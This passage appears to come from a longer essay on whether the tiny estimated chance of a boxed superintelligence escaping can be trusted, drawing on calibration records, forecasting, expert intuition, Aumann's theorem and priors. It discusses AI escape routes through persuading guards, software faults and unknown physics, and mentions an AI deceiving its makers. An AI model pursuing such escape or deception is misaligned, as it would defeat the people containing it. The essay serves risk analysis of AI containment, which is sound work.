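For more extreme claims, the discrepancy can be far larger than missing 7% of the time instead of 2%. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was off by three standard deviations because it relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. If errors followed a bell curve, one that large would occur about once in 370 measurements. Henrion and Fischhoff also describe six measurements of a quantity in particle physics that agreed reasonably well until 1973. Later values differed from their average by about seven standard deviations, which on a bell curve has a chance of roughly 1 in 400 billion. Some assumption was probably wrong, and the bell-curve calculation doesn't include that possibility.

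Millikan's value for the electron's charge was only 0.6% too low, and an error that small would hardly affect a safety argument for a box. Henrion and Fischhoff's results are a reason to distrust a calculated chance of one in a billion, but not to think that physicists often get the quantities themselves wrong by large factors.

### The Space Shuttle

After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the official investigation and wrote an appendix to its report. He found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

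NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, or one in about 68 flights. The probability of losing at least two is 39% if the chance of loss per flight is 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and less than one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated. This comparison slightly favours the engineers, since Feynman collected their figures after the first loss. But even counting only the 110 flights after *Challenger*, the result of one loss is over 300 times as probable on the engineers' figure as on the managers'.

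Engineers did not all agree, however. Feynman reported that the manufacturer's engineers put the chance of a Shuttle main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at one of NASA's centres put it at 1 in 300. How people arrived at a figure probably mattered more than their job. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. He allowed for early design faults, which gave 1 in 50, and thought that special care might get the rate somewhat below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was necessarily very close to 1. Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

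People who build a box for a superintelligence could easily make the officials' mistake, because they also need the chance of failure to be tiny. The safety officer's method would help them with software, but not with unknown physics.

### Why track records can't settle it

The Shuttle estimates could be checked because Shuttles failed fairly often. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 3,000 unrelated events a 1 in 1,000 chance, and another gives each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance. By the rule of three, the chance that none of the events happens is about 5% if the first forecaster is right. It is 74% if the second is right. Seeing none happen therefore favours the lower estimate by about 15 to 1, but doesn't rule out the higher one. Distinguishing one in a million from one in ten million equally well would require forecasts of three million events.

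Forecasting contests make errors in tiny probabilities even harder to see, because they score people on all their questions together. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the error adds $(q-p)^2$ to the score on average. Forecasting 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01, while forecasting 1% when the true chance is one in a million, which is wrong by a factor of 10,000, adds only 0.0001.

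In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the exact probability of every event, but G never reports a probability below 1%. F and G answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each would have to answer about a trillion questions for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

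That conclusion is too strong. The number of questions is so large mainly because F and G answer different ones, so luck hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, and a contest with only rare events would need far fewer. But the number of ordinary questions grows with the square of the precision required. If G refused to go below one in a million instead of 1%, it would take about 8 trillion questions to show that F was better, even if both answered the same ones. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right in practice about probabilities as small as those a box needs.

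They also argue that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Some contests use a logarithmic rule, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose the high end of their range. But this doesn't necessarily distort the estimate. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should say about 0.5%, the average, which also gives the best expected score.

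Researchers can partly address this problem by asking people about rare events with recorded frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings. Karger described an experiment of this kind to Rodriguez and Harris. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers. Morris also proposes using simulated worlds in which the experimenters know every probability, and asking people only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one. These methods could show whether a person can tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million, but not whether the same person can do so for an event with no record.

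### Whether to use made-up numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimates that have neither a reference class nor a tested model behind them, and they also apply this objection to the institute's 2022 forecasts. The experts and forecasters wrote long explanations of their estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor found no quantitative models in them and mostly speculation that anyone might engage in. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to study it. Estimates of the chance of escape from a box might instead be too low, since people who distrust boxes are unlikely to build one.

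Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that numbers are useful even without a reference class, because people can use them to find where they disagree. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. This person sees a 1% chance that an AI cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. Hickman's own extinction estimate in the example is 10%, and the same attack would raise it only to 10.2%, because she already expects something like it.

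The imaginary sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction after it, gives a risk of 1 in 100,000 from the attack alone, which is ten times the sceptic's original figure for the total risk. If someone who works with forecasts can make this mistake in a short example, other people's tiny probabilities probably contain many like it. But the mistake also supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called extinction "very unlikely".

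Her other evidence is less relevant to boxed AI. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February 2022, about two weeks before it happened, while some commentators were still ruling it out. That shows skill on a question with a mid-range probability and daily news. Friedman et al. also support the use of precise numbers, having found that geopolitical forecasts became less accurate when rounded to the verbal categories that intelligence analysts use. Neither result is much evidence about how reliable estimates near one in a million are.

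Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander both usually favour reasoning with probabilities, but they have disagreed about made-up ones. In *When (Not) To Use Probabilities* (2008), Yudkowsky accepted that the laws of probability always hold, but advised against turning a vague feeling into a figure and then calculating with it. He wrote that numbers should come from numbers. A made-up figure can make a feeling look like a measurement, and people may judge some questions better without one.

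Alexander took the other side in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013). His main example is a doctor interpreting a positive mammogram. Most doctors guess that the patient has about an 80% chance of cancer, when the right answer in the standard version of the problem is about 8%. A doctor who can't remember how common breast cancer is can make up a figure and put it into Bayes' rule. If the figure is wrong by less than a factor of ten, she will probably still do better than by trusting her first impression.

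Alexander's argument depends on that factor of ten. The doctor knows how accurate the test is and roughly how rare the disease is, so the calculation corrects a large error and adds a smaller one. Titotal makes a related point about the population of Tanzania. Someone who has no idea of the figure still knows it is between ten thousand and a few billion, which limits how wrong a guess can be, but the probability of a disaster has no such lower limit.

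Even a lot of data may not provide a reliable estimate of a tiny probability. Titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which deadlier attacks were steadily rarer, and extends the trend to the death of everyone on Earth. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction through terrorism in fifty years. But the data cover only about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. In the study, the slope of the trend also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the years. Across seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

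For a box, it seems sensible to follow Alexander when estimating the software channel and Yudkowsky when estimating unknown physics. An estimator might guess the rate of software failures to within a factor of ten or so, but nobody can claim that accuracy for the chance that an AI infers a new force from inside a sealed room. Writing down a figure may still help, because it can expose a contradiction or show which factor matters most, but the decision whether to switch the AI on shouldn't rest on the product of several such figures. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, argue from the history of measuring the speed of light that scientists can usefully investigate what might be wrong with a result without reducing their doubts to a number. A box's builders could likewise investigate how unknown physics might let the AI escape without putting a probability on it.

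### When an intuition deserves trust

Some intuitions are very good. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein long held opposing views on how far to trust intuition. Kahneman studied the errors people make in judging probabilities, and Klein studied experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds without comparing options. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with good feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

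Weather forecasters meet both conditions, because similar weather recurs and they find out the next day whether it rained. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts forecasters who know how much they know with the political experts studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose confidence readers should discount. It adds that people can tell the two kinds of expert apart only if the experts state their confidence and someone compares it with what happens. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on forecasts of threats to human survival is slow and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

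Feedback also has to concern the kind of event being forecast. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, studied forecasts of rare changes over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting shifts in borders. So expertise can help with forecasting rare events, but success with one kind is weak evidence of success with another.

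The conditions hold better for some parts of a box than for others. Professional security testers get quick, clear feedback, so their sense that a system is weak deserves attention, though their sense that it is secure deserves less because they have only tested it against attackers of roughly human ability. Engineers who build shielded rooms can measure leaks and learn from their mistakes, but only for signals their instruments can detect. A guard may feel sure of resisting persuasion, as the people who lost Yudkowsky's games did, but has probably never faced a persuader much better than any human.

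Physicists' intuitions about unknown physics have a mixed record. In 2011 the OPERA team in Italy reported that neutrinos from Geneva had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The stated significance was six standard deviations, or roughly a 1 in 500 million chance of so large a random error. Most physicists did not believe the result, because relativity had passed a century of tests, and in 2012 the team traced much of the discrepancy to a badly connected cable. The physicists' trained intuition was a much better guide than the calculated probability. But many physicists also expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the new particles predicted by a theory called supersymmetry, and it has not found them. Physicists seem better at judging that a well-tested law will hold in familiar conditions than at predicting what new physics lies beyond it.

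That is some reason to trust a physicist who says that no unknown force will carry a signal through an ordinary wall, but not to trust the exact probability the physicist might give. Someone can learn from a long series of successes that a law is reliable without learning whether it fails once in a million cases or once in a billion.

AI forecasters are unlikely to do better on this point at present, even though they can answer far more questions than people can. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews eleven analyses and finds that averaging several forecasts, recalibrating them, and capping them so they can't get too close to 0 or 1 all help. Capping improves the score by preventing a few disastrous errors on ordinary questions. But it also removes the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, so a good score with capping is no evidence that an AI can tell them apart.

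Intuition is hardest to justify for the third factor in the table above, the chance that an AI could infer an unknown effect from inside the box. Nobody has practice judging what a mind far better than their own can work out. The closest thing to feedback is the record of what people expected AI couldn't do, and in 2026 AI solved several problems that had defeated experts for decades. This is a reason to distrust a very low estimate based on the feeling that no one could infer such an effect. It doesn't justify a high estimate, because a new force might leave no evidence in the box to reason from.

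## Why people with different background knowledge start from different estimates

In November 2022, titotal, a computational physicist, and Greg Colbourn argued on the Effective Altruism Forum about how much a mind can discover just by thinking. Colbourn thought a superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. The exchange took place in the comments on Futerman's *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* (2022), a talk about different ways to study catastrophes.

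Titotal imagined a prehistoric man who can't die and spends a million years alone in a cave. Titotal thought the man could not come out with a working design for an atomic bomb, or plan a weapon that would kill everyone on Earth at once. Titotal also thought that a boxed AI that had seen a snapshot of the internet could not plan such a weapon, and that an AI with full access to the internet almost certainly could not do it within years or decades. Colbourn gave the man access to the internet and then answered yes to both questions about him. He answered "maybe" for the boxed AI and yes for the AI with full access, adding that it was "a failure of imagination to think otherwise". He expected the "maybe" to become a yes because the AI would very likely get out of its box, but that reasoning assumes a high chance of escape, so it can't be used to estimate that chance.

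Some of this disagreement was a misunderstanding. When titotal asked again about a man who had only his memories of hunting and gathering, Colbourn said the answer was obviously no, but that the case was irrelevant because a real AI would have data. They agreed that thought without data is not enough, but disagreed about how much a far better thinker could work out from existing data.

Titotal's doubts came from work in physics. Solving the quantum equations for a crystal exactly would take more computing time than the universe contains, so physicists use approximations and check them against experiments. Even then, predicting the properties of a single defect takes several days on a supercomputer and gives only a roughly correct answer. Someone with this experience will naturally distrust a complicated plan that has to work the first time. Colbourn relied on comparisons instead. A chimpanzee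 could not imagine how humans feed billions of people, and an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would do 19 years of thinking in ten minutes. Titotal replied that humans, after becoming cleverer than chimpanzees, still needed tens of thousands of years of trial and error to take over the world.

### How much a little data can reveal

Colbourn also recommended a short story that supports his side, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), in which humans are in the position of a boxed AI. The average IQ in their world is 140. Stars begin to flicker at a rate of one per second, and after six weeks people have received about 4.2 million bits, which they work out to be a picture. More pictures follow every ten years. By the third, physicists have a good theory of the five-dimensional universe the pictures come from, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. The senders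 turn out to be slow and not very bright, and the humans, who are living in a simulation the senders run, eventually get out.

Yudkowsky concludes that people use their observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that learning has a limit, since each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, but this limit is very high. Suppose a theory takes 1,000 bits to write down and so has a prior of about $2^{-1000}$. If every bit of evidence doubled its odds, 1,000 bits would bring it to about even odds, and the first picture in the story contains over 4,000 times that many bits.

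The argument is weakest on whether the bits are relevant to the question. Yudkowsky himself says that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. In a 2023 essay, titotal argues that a video of apples contains almost nothing about gravity as a force between masses. In ten seconds, the gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each one only about a billionth of a metre, far less than a light breeze would. (Titotal's own figure is more than ten times smaller because of a slip, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Two falling apples also drop side by side instead of towards each other, which looks like evidence against attraction to anyone who doesn't know there is a planet below. Titotal illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer-generated by software that contained neither Newton's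 law of gravity nor Einstein's.

Titotal seems right that nobody could *establish* general relativity from three frames. Yudkowsky claimed only that a superintelligence would think of it, which is much easier. The weaker claim could still matter for a boxed AI, which might try many possible effects without knowing which were real. But a plan with many steps, each depending on an untested guess, would probably fail. People who have spent their careers watching calculations fail will tend to give such a plan a lower chance of success than people who have spent theirs reading about how much better than ours minds could be.

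### Differences that come from evidence

If two people differ only because they have seen different evidence, they can combine what they know. Suppose an engineer and a physicist both start with odds of 1 to 100 that a particular box will let an AI escape. The engineer has evidence that is 10 times as probable if the AI will escape as if it won't, and so moves to 1 to 10. The physicist has evidence that is 1,000 times as probable if the AI will *not* escape, and moves to 1 to 100,000. Their odds now differ by a factor of 10,000. If the two pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, the pooled odds are

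$$\frac{1}{100} \times 10 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

Pooling evidence differs from compromising, because the pooled estimate can be lower than either person's own. If two people both start at odds of 1 to 100 that the AI escapes, and each finds independent evidence that lowers those odds by a factor of 10, each would be at 1 to 1,000 alone, but together they should be at 1 to 10,000.

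Multiplying the likelihood ratios is only correct if the engineer's and the physicist's evidence is independent. Suppose both had read the same inspection report, and each had counted it as a factor of 10 against escape. Multiplying their ratios would count the report twice, and the correct pooled odds would be 1 to 1,000.

Pooling evidence doesn't remove a difference in priors, because shared evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same factor. If the engineer had started at odds of 1 to 10 and the physicist at 1 to 100,000, their odds would still differ by a factor of 10,000 after they shared all their evidence.

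### Aumann's theorem

In the first version of the example, the engineer and the physicist wouldn't have to describe their evidence. Each knows that the other started at 1 to 100, so each can work out the other's likelihood ratio from the other's present odds. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a general result of this kind. If two people have the same prior, and their present probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, however different their evidence is.

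Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows *that*, and so on indefinitely. The theorem also assumes that both people update by Bayes's rule and that each knows what kinds of things the other could have learned, but not what the other actually learned.

The proof is short. Sort the possible states of the world into cells, so that the first person knows which cell contains the true state but can't tell apart the states inside it. Sort them again for the second person. Let $P$ be the smallest set of states that is common knowledge. It consists of whole cells $P_1, P_2, \dots$ of the first person's sorting. That person's probability for the event $A$ is common knowledge, so it must have the same value, $q_1$, in every one of these cells. With $p$ as the shared prior, this means that $p(A \cap P_j) = q_1\,p(P_j)$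 for each cell, and adding up the cells gives

$$p(A \cap P) = q_1\,p(P).$$

The same reasoning applied to the second person's cells gives $p(A \cap P) = q_2\,p(P)$, so $q_1 = q_2$. If the two people had different priors, the two equations would contain different functions $p$, and $q_1 = q_2$ would not follow.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, in which $A$ is true in states 1 and 4 and the real state is 1. One person, Ann, learns only that the state is 1 or 2. In state 3 or 4, she would have learned only that it was one of those two. The other person, Bob, learns only that the state isn't 4. Ann's probability for $A$ is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Bob can't rule out state 3, in which Ann would not know his probability.

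If they share their estimates, the difference disappears. Bob says "1/3", so Ann learns that the state isn't 4. If the state were 3, she would now know it and say "0". She says "1/2" instead, so Bob rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

People who argue about whether a boxed AI would escape rarely satisfy these conditions. They often give no number, or give numbers for different events, as Colbourn and titotal did when one imagined a man with the internet and the other a man without it. They also doubt each other's reasoning. Colbourn blamed titotal's view on a lack of imagination, and titotal thought the story Colbourn recommended gave AI ridiculous magical powers. Someone who attributes an opponent's estimate to a mistake has no reason to treat it as evidence. Aumann noted that even people who respect each other may suspect each other of systematic biases. He also recognized that,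 because such people often disagree, someone might take his theorem as evidence that people's priors differ.

### Where priors come from

The usual theory of rational belief sets no limit on how much people's priors can differ. *Rationality of Belief* describes how economists and decision theorists test beliefs only for internal consistency, as they do with tastes. By that standard, someone whose prior for escape is 1 in 2 and someone whose prior is 1 in 10 billion can both be rational. In practice, however, economists nearly always build models in which everyone has the same prior. The economist Stephen Morris (1995) asked why they do this when they readily accept that people have different preferences.

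Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that people can't have different priors without also disagreeing about where those priors came from. He imagines two astronomers who have seen the same data, but one believes the universe is finite and the other that it is infinite. Each can ask what they would have believed before finding out which prior they were going to have. Hanson calls this earlier state of belief a pre-prior. If $q_i$ is person $i$'s pre-prior and $p_1, \dots, p_N$ are the priors that everyone ends up with, he requires that for any event $E$

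$$q_i(E \mid p_1, \dots, p_N) = p_i(E).$$

A person's prior should equal the probability they would reach by treating who received which prior as evidence. Suppose an astronomer thinks a finite universe would be just as likely if the astronomer and a colleague had received each other's priors. Under the formula, the probability of a finite universe is the astronomer's own prior in the actual case and the colleague's prior in the swapped case, so the two priors must be equal. Astronomers whose priors differ must therefore each believe that their own prior came from a process that was better at tracking the size of the universe.

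Most influences on a person's outlook probably don't depend on whether that outlook is justified. A gene for optimism, for example, would not be more common in worlds where optimism was justified. A physicist who trusts sealed rooms might admit that if she had studied AI instead, she would distrust them. If her choice of degree had nothing to do with whether a box can contain an AI, then by Hanson's argument she is not entitled to favour the prior she happened to acquire. Her training may also have taught her facts about walls and signals, but those are evidence that she can share.

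Hanson writes in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that almost everyone who hears this argument seems persuaded. Wei Dai was not, and replied with an example that is discussed in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. The robot knows this, and can keep the belief it was given without breaking any law of probability. Hanson's condition implies that something is wrong with the robot, but doesn't specify which belief it should adopt instead. Hanson answered that he was adding one requirement to rationality, and that a complete recipe for becoming rational was too much to ask for. That is a fair defence of the requirement, but it doesn't give the physicist a new estimate.

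### The search for a neutral starting point

People can still start from different estimates even if they all give up their own priors for a neutral one. The usual way to choose a neutral prior is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them, but people can divide up the same possibilities in different ways.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the standard example in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes cubes with edges up to 2 centimetres long, and three people who know the same facts estimate the chance that the next cube has an edge of 1 centimetre or less. Someone who is indifferent about the length will say 1/2. The faces have areas of up to 4 square centimetres, and a 1-centimetre cube has faces of 1 square centimetre, so someone who is indifferent about the area will say 1/4. The volumes go up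 to 8 cubic centimetres, so someone who is indifferent about the volume will say 1/8.

The discrepancy is much larger for a boxed AI. Suppose a builder knows nothing about $p$, the chance that the AI escapes. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, as Laplace assumed, the probability that $p$ is below one in a million is itself one in a million. If the builder instead treats every order of magnitude from one in a trillion up to 1 as equally likely, that probability is 1/2. The average value of $p$ falls from 50% to just under 4%, and would fall further if the builder allowed values below one in a trillion.

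Treating every outcome as equally likely gives no stable answer either, because the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. If the outcomes are "escape" and "no escape", the probability of escape is 1/2. If "escape" is split into four outcomes, by whether it happens mainly through people, software, known physics or unknown physics, the probability of escape is 4/5.

Assigning equal probability to each outcome works well for dice because the faces are physically symmetrical. Nobody has found a similar symmetry for the escape of a superintelligence. Solomonoff induction, which Yudkowsky uses in his story as the upper limit on what anyone could infer, starts from $2^{-K}$ priors based on program length. These priors depend on the choice of programming language.

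### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have also asked what someone should do after learning that an equally capable person has reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) describes two friends who each work out a restaurant bill in their heads, one getting $43 per person and the other $45. In past disagreements, each has been right about equally often. Christensen thinks each should now regard the two answers as about equally likely.

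Another of Christensen's examples is closer to a dispute about boxing an AI. Two doctors study the same patient, and only two theories could explain the symptoms. Theory A is simpler, but theory B fits the data slightly better. The first doctor cares more about simplicity and gives A 65%, while the second cares more about fit and gives A 35%. If A is true, the patient needs an excruciating treatment. Christensen argues that the first doctor can't order it while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's view just as well. The first doctor should either conclude that the colleague has weighed the evidence badly or move towards the colleague's view. The same applies to a builder who is about to switch on an AI against a colleague's advice.

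Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that people should give the conclusion of someone with equally good judgment the same weight as their own. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a long series of close finishes, and one of them is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right about 70 times and would consider themselves the better judge, without ever learning which horse won. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that the friend's confidence should have been 50%.

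He allows an exception when the other person's answer looks crazy. If one friend calculates that a modest dinner comes to $28 each and the other gets $280, the first can reasonably stay confident, because absurd-looking totals are usually mistakes. But if each finds the other's answer absurd, they have to ask who has usually been right in such cases. Friends who often eat together may know, but Colbourn and titotal had no record of settled disputes about superintelligence to consult.

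The philosopher Thomas Kelly rejects the equal weight view, on which people should give an equal's opinion as much weight as their own. In *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) argued that once someone has examined the evidence thoroughly, an equal's disagreement is not by itself a good reason to change their mind. According to Elga, Kelly thinks the right response depends on who has in fact judged the evidence correctly. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2010) adds a case in which one person gives a hypothesis 70%, another gives it slightly less, and both accept that either figure would be reasonable. It is hard to see why they should have to adopt a figure midway between the two. To insist that they must, a defender of equal weight needs the *uniqueness thesis*, that any body of evidence makes exactly one level of confidence rational. Kelly finds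 this thesis less plausible the more finely one measures confidence.

Kelly's objection is strong for tiny probabilities, since no evidence about unknown physics could make an estimate of one in a million rational and one in two million irrational. It is weaker when estimates differ by as much as a factor of 10,000, which is enough to change what a builder should do. The advice to follow whoever has judged the evidence correctly is little use when nobody can tell who that is. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (Weatherson 2013) raises a different problem for the equal weight view. Capable philosophers reject the view, so by its own standard anyone who holds it should become less confident in it.

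### Which expert to follow

All this assumes that people know who their equals are. In everyday disagreements they often don't, as the philosopher Jonathan Matheson recognizes in work described in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*. People share only some of their information, and it is unclear who is better placed to judge. Elga has no general rule for rating advisers, but he points out that one can rate the same person differently on different subjects.

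Experts in different fields can each judge part of the question. A physicist is the best judge of whether any force could carry a signal through the wall, a security engineer is the best judge of how often careful people leave a system open by mistake, and an AI researcher knows most about what present models can do. But none of these fields covers what a superintelligence could infer about physics from inside a box. A physicist like titotal knows how hard it is to get reliable conclusions from limited data, while an AI researcher may know how often people have underestimated machines, so each has a reason to think the other is outside their field.

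Doubt about which expert to follow works like doubt about a safety argument, and usually pushes the estimate towards the more worried expert's. Take the engineer at 1 to 10 and the physicist at 1 to 100,000, and suppose a builder is 99% sure that the physicist's figure is the right one to use and otherwise would use the engineer's. The chance of escape is then

$$0.99 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.09 \approx 0.0009,$$

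or about 1 in 1,100, which is roughly 90 times the physicist's own figure. A builder who trusted the two equally would get about 1 in 22.

Averaging the orders of magnitude of their odds instead gives 1 to 1,000. If the engineer and the physicist had started from the same prior and gathered independent evidence, as in the first example, the right answer would be 1 to 10,000. The experts' odds are the same in every case, so the builder can't choose between these answers without finding out how each expert arrived at those odds.

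## Whether evidence or discussion can bring the estimates together

A builder who can't choose between the engineer's figure and the physicist's might hope that new evidence or discussion will eventually lead the two experts to agree. Mathematicians have worked out when shared evidence produces agreement, and forecasters have run experiments on discussion.

### When opinions merge

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) traces the hope of agreement to the statistician Leonard Savage. He wrote in 1954 that people who update by Bayes's rule will eventually learn the truth if they give it some probability at the start and keep receiving informative evidence. Two people who see the same evidence should then end up agreeing, however far apart they began.

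David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved an exact result of this kind in 1962. Two people with priors $P$ and $Q$ watch the same endless series of observations $x_1, x_2, \dots$ After $n$ observations, let

$$d_n = \sup_A \left| P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right|.$$

Let $d_n$ be the largest difference between the two people's probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, for any event in the rest of the series. If every event that has probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$, then $d_n$ shrinks to zero with probability 1 according to $Q$. If the two people agree about which events have probability zero, both can be certain that their predictions will merge. Aumann's theorem is about people with the same prior and different evidence, whereas here the priors differ and the evidence is shared.

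QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, illustrates merging with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One person starts out expecting 11% heads and the other 89%. After 600 simulated flips, the first gives the next flip about a 63.5% chance of landing heads and the second about 64.7%. Their opinions still haven't merged completely, because $d_n$ is 0.23, which means they differ by 23 percentage points on some questions about the rest of the series.

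The condition about zero probabilities rules out certainty. If one person is sure that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and the other is sure that it is 70%, no number of flips will make them agree. Likewise, no evidence can change the estimate of someone who gives escape through unknown physics a probability of exactly zero, but evidence can change an estimate of one in a trillion.

The theorem guarantees very little about a boxed superintelligence. It applies to an endless series of observations, and nobody has ever observed a boxed superintelligence. It doesn't specify how long estimates take to merge. It also covers only predictions about what people will observe, so two people could agree about every future instrument reading and still disagree about whether undetectable signals are getting out.

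Even strong evidence can leave people far apart. Suppose one person puts the chance that a box will fail at 10% and another puts it at one in a million. They then learn something that both consider 1,000 times as probable if the box will fail as if it won't. The first person's estimate rises to about 99%, and the second person's rises to about 0.1%. Both have multiplied their odds by 1,000, but the gap between their estimates has grown from about 10 percentage points to about 99. To bring both estimates to at least 99%, the evidence would have to be about 100 million times as probable if the box will fail as if it won't.

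A single piece of evidence almost never has a ratio that large. The ratio is at most 1 divided by the chance of seeing the evidence if the box is sound, so a report that would appear one time in a thousand with a sound box can't have a ratio above 1,000. Eight independent reports with a ratio of 10 each would together be enough.

### When people read the evidence differently

In that calculation both people accepted the same likelihood ratio. Acemoglu and colleagues found that even slight doubt about how the evidence relates to the question can keep people from ever agreeing.

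Their main example also applies to a box. Two people watch a long series of tests, each of which the box passes or fails. Before the tests, the first person thinks the probability that the box is sound is 1/3, and the second thinks it is 2/3. The first expects a sound box to pass about 70% of the tests and a leaky box about 30%, while the second expects 75% and 25%. Both also think there is a very small chance that the tests reveal nothing about soundness.

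If the pass rate settles at 70%, it matches what the first person expects from a sound box, so that person becomes almost certain that the box is sound. The second person would not expect this rate from either a sound or a leaky box, so decides that the tests are uninformative and returns to the original estimate of 2/3. If the rate settles at 75%, the second person becomes almost certain and the first returns to 1/3. Each expects to learn the truth and expects the other not to. Both expect future tests to have the same pass rate as past ones, so their predictions of test results merge, as Blackwell and Dubins proved, but they still disagree about whether the box is sound.

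Agreement doesn't always break down in this way. In one family of cases, Acemoglu and colleagues found that whether it does depends on how quickly each person's probabilities fall for increasingly surprising pass rates. If they fall as fast as a bell curve, the disagreement disappears as the doubt does, but if they fall more slowly, it can persist. People can also nearly agree for a long time and then move apart because they start to use finer details of the evidence, which they interpret differently.

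Doubting whether a test is reliable is often sensible. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that radioactive residue at three sites in a country would be strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere would suggest a faulty test. Similarly, one unexplained signal outside an AI's box would be alarming, but unexplained signals in every room of the building would probably mean that the detector was broken.

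### The argument that no stable number exists

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, goes further and argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't canonical, even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. A probability is canonical, in the essay's sense, if all reasonable scientific frameworks lead to about the same value from the available evidence. The chance that a particular asteroid hits the Earth is canonical, for example, because astronomers agree about how orbits work and each new sighting narrows the estimate.

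The essayist uses two comparisons for advanced AI as illustrations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which it is more like an approaching asteroid. Someone who starts from the surgery comparison may find safe outcomes natural, while someone who starts from the asteroid may find disaster natural. Another year without a catastrophe fits both frameworks equally well, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the prior odds don't change, which the essayist calls evidential screening.

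If evidence can't settle the odds, they depend on the priors. The essayist sets each hypothesis's prior in proportion to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that expresses it, so the priors depend on the language used. "The AI deceives its makers" might be short in a language built around Yudkowsky's concepts and long in one built around Bostrom's. A program that translates between the languages limits the difference. If translation adds at most 10 bits in each direction, the odds between two hypotheses can change by a factor of at most $2^{20}$, or about a million.

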